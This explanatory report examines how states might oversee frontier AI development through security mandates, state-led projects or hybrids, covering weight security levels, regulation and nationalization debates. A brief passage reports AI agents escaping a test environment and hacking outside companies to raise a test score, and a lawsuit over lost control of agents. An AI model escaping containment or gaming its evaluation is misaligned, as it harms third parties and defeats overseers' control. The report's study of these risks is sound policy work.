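# State oversight of frontier AI development: self-governance, state-led projects and hybrids

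## What a government can control in frontier AI development, and three ways to divide it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same model can help a bank's programmers fix their code and help an intelligence agency find weak points in a rival's network, so governments have to decide how much of this work to leave to companies. They can pass laws, send inspectors, sign contracts, buy shares or take over the training themselves.

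A frontier developer is any company or other body that trains frontier AI models. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. It adjusts these numbers over months, on thousands of specialized chips, until the model gives good answers. The weights are then, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without paying to train it.

### What a copied file is worth

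According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), a competitor needs computing power, training data and a stock of algorithmic improvements to train a rival model from scratch. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars.

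Someone who copies the weights skips all of that. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, and may be able to infer it from the file. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the copy.

Developers also have valuable knowledge that is not in the weights file, such as their training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of weights with the theft of methods. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method is useful only to a thief with enough chips and engineers, who can then apply it to every later model. Methods also leak more easily, because a researcher can reveal one in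 a short conversation, whereas a frontier model's weights run to terabytes and sit on servers that can be monitored. Protecting methods therefore interferes more with people's daily work than protecting weights does.

RAND sees no value in securing any particular copy of a model's weights once the developer has published them, as the makers of open-weight models do.

### The decisions, and how far a state can reach into each

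A frontier model requires six kinds of decision, and a company or a state could make any of them. The first is how to guard the weights, and against whom. The next three are what to train, when to release it, and which uses to permit, such as whether an army may use the model to choose targets. The fifth is who may work on the models, which can involve background checks and clearances. The last is who pays for the work and takes the profit.

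The other controls depend on security. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft of a powerful system's weights could seriously undermine a government's ability to respond to an emergency. It could also undermine a company's control, because whoever obtained the weights could ignore the company's rules on release and use.

A state can also expand its role in each decision gradually. Belfield describes developers first notifying the government of a planned training run, later submitting a risk assessment, and eventually waiting for approval. Oversight of release could grow in the same way, with developers first sharing their own safety tests, independent bodies then testing the model, and a regulator eventually deciding whether to authorize deployment. Pre-release review is government testing before the public can use a model, whether or not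 the government can stop the release. Licensing is a rule that nobody may train or release a model without official permission. Belfield would enforce compliance through the supply of advanced chips, since a company that refused oversight could not get enough of them for a frontier run.

### Three arrangements

Under self-governance, developers decide what to train, test and release, under rules they write or agree among themselves. A government can add a security mandate, which legally requires developers to protect weights and related secrets to a stated standard, and leave the other decisions to them. In state-led development, a government directs the training of frontier models, whether or not it owns the companies. In a hybrid, private developers build the models, and the state makes some of the decisions or has some ownership.

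| Decision | Self-governance under a security mandate | State-led development | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | State sets the standard and checks it; developer does the work | State | State sets the standard, and its agencies may help meet it |
| What to train | Developer | State | Developer, sometimes after notice to the state or with its permission |
| When to release | Developer | State | Developer proposes; state reviews and may hold a veto |
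| Permitted uses | Developer, within ordinary law | State | Developer for commercial uses; law or contract settles military ones |
| Who may work on the models | Developer, subject to any vetting in the standard | State, through clearances | Developer, with state clearance for sensitive work |
| Who pays and who profits | Private investors | Mostly the state pays; companies may keep some profit if they survive as owners or contractors | Mostly private investors; the state may hold shares |

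These are typical cases, and an actual country could well mix them. The mandate in the self-governance column also requires the state to do more than set a standard. A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security rules identified four elements behind compliance: leadership and institutional capacity, the requirements themselves, verification, and enforcement. So even self-governance, which leaves the most to developers, involves on-site inspection.

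Hybrids vary more than the single column can show. A state might own nothing but hold a veto over release, or it might provide funding and share decisions. Belfield sketches a hybrid close to state-led development, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would conduct frontier training runs at heavily guarded sites.

### Five levels of security

A security mandate has to specify what kind of attacker to defend against. The usual terms for this come from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

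| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | Access only through software that resists copying, a programme against insider threats |
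| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

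A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined leading state. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The same year, Belfield wrote that no company met even SL3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first detailed set of requirements for the top level, appeared in May 2026.

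The security level a government requires affects which decisions in the table it controls. An SL2 mandate would barely change how a company runs. SL4 includes vetting investors and putting leak prevention ahead of other company goals. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence, and RAND thought more research was needed before a developer could serve customers under those conditions. A government that ordered SL5 would therefore indirectly decide who may work on the models, and perhaps when the public gets them, even if the law left both decisions to the developer.

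### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity. Under ordinary voting rules, a stake of that size would give the public a share of the profits but almost no say over a training run. The government might have more influence in practice, because it also regulates the companies and buys from them. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) said Washington held equity in 40 companies and described the stakes as bids for control.

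Government control without ownership predates AI. In the United States, private actors may not develop nuclear weapons and may do other nuclear work only under strict rules. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws a parallel with AI, arguing that the state wants to control strategic applications and does not need to own the underlying mathematics. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise argues that a government could achieve something close to nationalization without nationalizing any company.

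In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) gave that name to the gradual growth of government control through many separate powers, without a takeover. They list thirteen sets of powers, including oversight, limits on customers, personnel rules, control of computing power and shareholding. They expect the US government to use more of these powers as its security concerns grow. They think a full takeover is unlikely because companies worth more than a trillion dollars have built frontier models into the rest of their business and would fight a takeover in court and in politics.

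A reader who commented on the essay argued that officials would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles if they came to believe that superintelligence (AI far beyond human experts) was near and dangerous. The reply was that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, mainly over uses that affect national security, and that owning the companies would add legal and political trouble for an uncertain gain. They disagree mostly about how alarmed a government is likely to become.

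By June 2026, an essay in the policy journal The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, had described soft nationalization in the United States as already under way. The process starts with visibility through reporting and testing, followed by conditional permission for some training runs and releases, and then operational integration with military and intelligence agencies. Seizure is a last resort, used in a crisis or if all the earlier stages fail.

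### Barnett and Scher's scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out four scenarios in a classification built around risk. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They favour a scenario in which countries jointly build the means to halt frontier development and then use them. In another, rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The remaining two, Light-Touch and the US National Project, correspond roughly to self-governance and state-led development.

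In Light-Touch, chief executives or boards stay in charge. The government may require security measures and help with them, and it may buy from AI companies much as it does from defence contractors. In the National Project, the government takes increasingly direct control, perhaps by merging the developers or backing one of them. The aims are to keep powerful AI from China and from terrorists, and to reach superintelligence first.

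Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control, meaning AI that disempowers humanity, as high in both the National Project and Light-Touch scenarios. They rate the risk of misuse as low in the National Project and high in Light-Touch, because a central project can keep dangerous models out of circulation. They rate the risks of war and of lasting entrenchment of a bad or authoritarian order as high in the National Project and moderate in Light-Touch. A government that openly races for superintelligence alarms its rivals in a way that companies doing business as usual do not. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements from the description of each scenario, and the two endorse neither scenario.

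Two things complicate the comparison. A security mandate would not stop developers from openly releasing capable models, which causes part of the misuse in Light-Touch. The scheme also has no separate category for hybrids. Barnett and Scher treat softer government involvement as a weaker form of the National Project, although they also think Light-Touch cannot last once private models start to matter for national security. If they are right, the United States would spend at least some time between Light-Touch and a National Project, the situation they discuss least.

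### One discovery under three arrangements

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model and learns that it finds thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Defenders could use the model to repair the flaws, but attackers could use it to exploit them. The Cairo Review describes a similar case, in which Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software.

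Under self-governance with a security mandate, the company's own testers are the first to learn of a dangerous capability, followed by its executives and perhaps its board. The government finds out if the company chooses to tell it, or if the mandate ties the required security level to what a model can do, since inspectors would then need to know. The chief executive or the board decides whether to release the model. Officials can order better protection for the weights, but they cannot forbid a release on the ground that the model is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with developers' staff, staffed hotlines and resident auditors. Any of these would inform officials sooner, but the company would still decide on release.

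In a state-led project, the officials in charge learn of the discovery through their own chain of command, and intelligence agencies probably learn of it soon after. They may discuss other options before they discuss public release. An agency such as the US National Security Agency, which both defends government networks and breaks into foreign ones, has reasons both to report the flaws to software makers and to keep them secret. The head of government can overrule the project's managers. A legislature can cut the project's funding or change the law if it finds out, but secrecy makes that less likely. The engineers can object or resign.

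A hybrid with a veto divides control between the company and the state. The company is the first to learn what a new model can do and must tell the reviewing agency, which runs its own tests. The company then proposes a release, perhaps to a few trusted users. In Belfield's version, the regulator can refuse until the company has run more tests, added safeguards or retrained the model. The company might appeal to a court, and the head of government might overrule the agency. If the state holds a minority of shares and no veto, any representative it has on the board finds out when the other directors do and can be outvoted.

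All of these procedures take time, and if someone steals the weights before a decision is reached, the decision on release no longer matters. They also depend on settling beforehand who has the final say. Nobody had settled this when the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 2026. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision.

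## The case for requiring security and leaving the rest to developers

The case for requiring security and leaving the rest to developers is that governments and companies are good at different things. Governments can investigate spy rings, intercept foreign agencies' messages and check job applicants against classified records, while companies cannot. Companies also have too little reason to spend on security, because much of the damage from a stolen model may fall on others, such as a hospital whose network the thief breaks into. Even a modest chance of theft would justify rules if the harm were large enough.

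Developers are better placed than the government to judge the models themselves, because they work with them every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the public relies on large developers to learn what the newest models can do. They expect this to continue even under strong regulation, and they describe the government as short of technical expertise. Competition is also a safeguard, because one company's mistake about a model doesn't bind the others, whereas a single regulator's mistake might.

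In June 2026 Adam Thierer applied a similar argument to the whole market, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Thierer sees markets as a process in which firms try out rival ideas and discover which ones work. Officials who co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and Thierer expects stagnation to follow. He rejects partial ownership as firmly as full ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government hold half of each large AI company, and favours broad taxes and generally applicable regulation instead. A security mandate can be consistent with this argument because it doesn't require officials to choose between firms or technical approaches, although an expensive one would favour the companies that can already afford it.

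Private development also spreads power across more than one institution. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes "a kind of dual veto" in which company and government both hold significant power. To misuse a model, an official would need the company's help, and a company would have to get around the law. Four or five developers are still very few, so supporters can claim only that this is better than having a single developer.

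### Which companies to cover

A security mandate first has to define which developers it covers. Many proposals do this by the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such thresholds go out of date quickly. OpenAI's o1, released that autumn, got much of its ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. It also did better when given more time to work on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

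Computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computation used to generate training data with another model. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would be worse in one respect, because it would discourage developers from testing for it.

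Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This approach suits a security mandate particularly well because some security failures don't involve a particular model. A developer might guard a valuable training method badly, for example, or hire a saboteur because it didn't vet applicants.

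A company might try to avoid the law by splitting itself into parts that each spend less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models, whose makers the law wouldn't cover. This gap matters less for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that many people can build.

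They take no position on how strict the duties should be, and describe a range from publishing information to the constant inspections and personnel clearances used in nuclear power. Ball, who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### What a security mandate would require

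The core of the mandate is a target security level. On RAND's scale, a government might require SL3 from every covered developer, and SL4 from any developer whose models can find large numbers of serious software flaws. It would set a deadline for each level and specify who decides when a model has that capability.

Staff vetting deals with people who already have access. The developer would list the jobs that involve weights or secret training methods, and the state would run background checks on the people in them. Checks would have to continue after hiring, because someone can run into debt or come under pressure from a foreign government years later. Vetting is a considerable burden for an industry that recruits worldwide, and a slow clearance office could leave a developer short of researchers for months.

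Isolation makes the weights hard to steal. The developer keeps full copies on as few machines as possible, and staff use the model through software that returns answers but never the weights themselves. Hardware limits how much data can leave. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, sending out a one-terabyte file would take 100 days, giving defenders a good chance of noticing. A service with hundreds of millions of users sends out far more than that in ordinary traffic, so the tightest caps suit storage sites and unreleased models better than the servers that customers use.

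Intelligence agencies would warn developers about the groups attacking them and their methods, and developers would report break-ins promptly. Some company staff would need clearances to receive the warnings. Attack tests would then show whether the security measures work. A government team or government-approved contractor would try to steal a dummy weights file, and only a few executives would know about the attempt. The developer would fix the weaknesses the team found and then be tested again.

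Penalties have to be large enough to matter to companies with billions in revenue. A sensible law would punish companies for neglecting the standard or hiding a breach, but not simply because a foreign state had stolen from them. Otherwise victims would have a strong reason to hide thefts, and the agencies would lose the reports they need.

The developer would make the other decisions, including what to charge and which customers to serve. Courts could still hold it liable under ordinary law for harm its products caused.

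### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

A security mandate does not settle who should own the developers. Bostrom proposes letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in companies working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most fields. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by the host government, with stronger corporate governance than usual and legal protection against seizure. Bostrom thinks the situation in June 2025 was already fairly close to this model, so the proposal is partly an argument for keeping existing arrangements.

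In the fullest version, a single American "AGI Corp" sells several classes of share, and anyone can buy the ordinary class. Classes with 10 or 1,000 votes per share might go only to founders, or to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Rival powers may also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The US government promises not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes, and the company places some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom also suggests remote switches that would let a group of foreign governments, acting together, shut down the data centres if the US government broke its promises.

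The reasoning is that property rights are older and better tested than a new institution built for AGI would be. Wealthy and powerful shareholders have a reason to defend the company's independence. Rival states that can share in the profits and votes have somewhat less reason to race or sabotage. Bostrom expects this to make their own projects less urgent only "at the margins".

Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding is fairer to the world than an American state project. The comparison uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans, 4.2 percent of humanity, owned equal parts of a national project and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. The difference is small and concerns profits more than control,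 which could be far more concentrated if founders hold shares with 1,000 votes each.

Some features of Bostrom's model make strict security harder. RAND's SL4 includes vetting investors, but Bostrom wants rival governments to be among them. Data centres in several countries give thieves more targets, and a remote shutdown switch is another system to attack. A stock market listing may also force a company to disclose information useful to its competitors. Bostrom recognizes some of these problems and would spread the data centres only as far as security permits.

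The model also gives the state powers beyond security. The host government can block an unsafe product or halt development until the company meets safety standards. Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI improves very fast, and for that case he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or placing officials inside the company. Either arrangement would make the model a hybrid. Bostrom's main addition to the case for self-governance is a way to make private ownership acceptable to people outside the United States.

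### Security duties in European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the hardware they run on. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Signatories write down which attackers they intend to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outside groups, which makes the standard close to SL3. Signatories also keep a record of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, restrict access, run background checks and have outside reviewers test their defences. They must report a serious security breach within five days. A developer is exempt if a more capable model is already free to download.

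OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. The underlying duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the six parts of a full mandate, the Code mainly lacks intelligence sharing and a target level that the state chooses.

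California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is lighter. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. However, the law sets no minimum level of protection, and developers must report the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The law also faces federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

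Both systems let the developer write much of its own standard, and that works only if developers keep their word.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased weights by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the commitments into a rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On weight security the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

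These scores measure disclosure, and a company can guard its weights well while saying little about it. Describing defences in detail may even help an attacker. But the public can't tell whether a company that says little is secure, which is a good argument for confidential inspections. The list also included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose models would not be a foreign intelligence service's main targets.

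In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety, and the best grade was C+. The index covers much more than weight security, so it can't show whether protection against theft has improved since the White House study.

Events in 2026 also raised doubts about whether developers can contain their own models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a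 Stopping Point* (2026). A security mandate would help somewhat, because isolating a system to prevent theft also makes it harder for an agent to escape, but it would not settle whether the company should have been training such an agent.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits, and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers answer that kind of question together. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or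 what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

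Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, and a lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify revealing this. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point when models began to solve open mathematical problems. At a loss of 0.99, the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and at 0.76 that number falls to 2.1. Pachocki places the next stage of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 2.0 continuations.

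Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but identified serious problems with using loss as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. Loss is also measured before reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. In Kaplan's data, GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites the later o3, which had roughly GPT-4o's loss and scored 149. A limit on loss might therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

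Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about computing thresholds applies here too, and Ivanov has now estimated the size of the problem. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models with the same perplexity and found that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75). If the same holds at the frontier, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly once developers under a cap put all their effort into other methods.

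A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a cap would do some good, perhaps as part of a larger scheme, but rank it below other ways of slowing down. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of evaluators inside the companies and independent testers, which would make cheating harder. Neither of OpenAI's essays includes any outside check. As of early December, the developers shared an interest in a limit but had not agreed on one, and nobody could compare their two curves.

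### When rivals punish caution

The most obvious problem with self-governance is that a careful company may lose to a careless one. Axios compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Bostrom similarly argues that if a front-runner pauses to add safeguards while competitors are close behind, a less scrupulous developer may win the race. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, but the labs mostly kept building.

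Supporters can answer that developers do sometimes act cautiously. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence for their view, but the pause followed an agent's escape from a training environment, and a company that pauses after an accident may not pause to prevent one.

A better reply is that a security mandate removes part of the problem. If every American developer must meet SL3, none gains by skimping on security. Good security also protects the time by which a developer's best models lead a rival's, and a company that expects to keep that lead can use some of it for testing. Protecting a lead doesn't help much when two companies are level, and the mandate doesn't bind developers abroad.

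For decisions on training and release, developers would need an agreement they could trust. OpenAI's proposal presents shared rules as a way to keep cautious labs from falling behind, and in its policy plans OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards "with or without government support". But signatories to a voluntary agreement can't be sure that the others are complying, and competitors who agree to hold back a product may violate antitrust law. Bostrom's single-company version would remove the rivals by having the government suppress or merge them, but this would give up the competition that Thierer values.

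Many people inside the companies have concluded that they need the state for this as well. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). A government with such tools would be deciding whether to slow development, as well as how well companies must guard their weights.

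## The case for a state-led project

A government that can order companies to slow down still depends on those companies to build the models. Supporters of a state-led project want the government to direct development, for different reasons. Some fear that China will reach superintelligence first, some fear an AI that nobody can control, and others, on the political left, object to a handful of billionaires owning the technology.

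### The national security argument

The best-known argument for a state-led project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. If he is right, the United States is leaving its most important defence programme to start-ups whose chief executives are not accountable to voters and whose security could not keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service.

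Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast. He expects that some frightening event, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs, would change minds in Washington as quickly as Covid did in March 2020. A project would then be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In early December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still training their models separately, so it is too soon to judge the forecast. Aschenbrenner advises starting early, because a government that steps in at the last moment will be too late to protect the secrets.

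The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). This was the first of the report's ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Both measures are ways of buying from companies, and the recommendation does not include a cost or specify an agency to run the programme. A year later, the Commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's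 *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI to electricity rather than to the atomic bomb. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but private firms developed it and still produce most of it, and armies buy it from them. The bomb is a finished weapon, whereas AI may be more like an ingredient that becomes useful when combined with other tools and local knowledge. If so, a government could keep its military uses of AI secret without controlling the whole industry.

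The comparison works well for a model that helps an office write reports, but less well for one that can design weapons or break into networks by itself. A model can also be copied onto a disk, unlike a power station. So the dispute is largely about how much a future model will be able to do alone.

### The safety argument

A state-led project could remove one obstacle to caution, the fear of losing to a careless domestic competitor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's safety policy, which let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single national project could set one threshold for stopping, and no American rival would overtake it. This works only if the state also prevents everyone else in the country from training frontier models.

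Aschenbrenner discusses using some of the lead to work on safety. If tests of a new system gave ambiguous results, the head of a project could delay the next training run by three months, while separate companies would have to negotiate the delay. Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI (Harris and Harris, 2025), argues that the market rewards controls that protect a company's brand and neglects methods that might still work on a superintelligence. It proposes using public funds to pay for research on those methods.

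However, foreign rivals would remain, and stopping might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China than for a company. Hadshar and Davidson make this point in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and also think regulation could reduce much of the racing between companies. The safety argument is therefore strongest if the country has a comfortable lead and regulation has failed.

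### The public ownership argument

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) bases his case on the industry's warnings about its own products. He points out that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, yet the researcher's colleagues keep building it. The public can't see inside the labs, so it can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. Ackerman considers either possibility a reason to nationalize the companies.

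Some readers took the column for a bailout proposal. Ackerman (2026) replied in November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman called the matter a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the people or a few owners rule.

Other writers on the left give different reasons for nationalization. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI companies because they built their models from humanity's collective work, and that any public rescue of the industry should come with public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that Congress wait until the two companies fail financially, then turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their computing as a regulated utility, like water or power.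 They want these laboratories to stop pursuing AGI and make AI useful to the public, whereas Aschenbrenner wants a national project to pursue AGI faster.

Ackerman's plan conflicts with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Reason (2026) argued that even Senator Sanders's half-ownership plan would violate it, and the full confiscation Ackerman proposes would be harder to defend. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left, describing AI as a machine for devaluing workers' knowledge, which a change of owner would not alter. Schneier and Sanders could answer that a public owner can decide what to build, but the government would also face pressure to use AI to cut its own wage bill.

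### How to form the project

A government needs legal authority first. Ackerman would rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the government might use the Act to make companies accept its contracts and to control the distribution of chips until nobody outside the project has enough for a frontier training run. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is contested. In an earlier piece for Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman concedes that the Act may not stretch to outright nationalization. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse.

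A merger that the companies accept would avoid that fight. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) in a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. The relationship might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

The next step is to pool the chips, which is harder than merging the companies that own them. Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, report that several teams had studied whether an existing data centre could be made secure enough and had preliminarily concluded that it could not. Intelligence specialists also thought that links between campuses in different states would be too exposed. A merged project might therefore need a new site before it could safely train on all its chips together. The site would need parts that some operators can buy only from China.

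Staff and weights would move to that site. Aschenbrenner imagines a few hundred core researchers working there under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Official clearances take so long that Harris and Harris suggest using private background checks instead. They say a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, so the project would have to decide whether it could do without them. It would also have to delete or lock away older copies of the weights, which thieves could otherwise steal from the old servers.

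Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy is the most likely owner of a state-led project, because it already runs supercomputers and has experience with nuclear security. They use the nuclear chain of command as a model for deciding which actions need several independent approvals and which an operator may take alone. The comparison has limits, because a nuclear commander chooses whether to fire and at what, while someone with access to a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything. The project would therefore need to check the instructions as well as the people giving them. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials, noting that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

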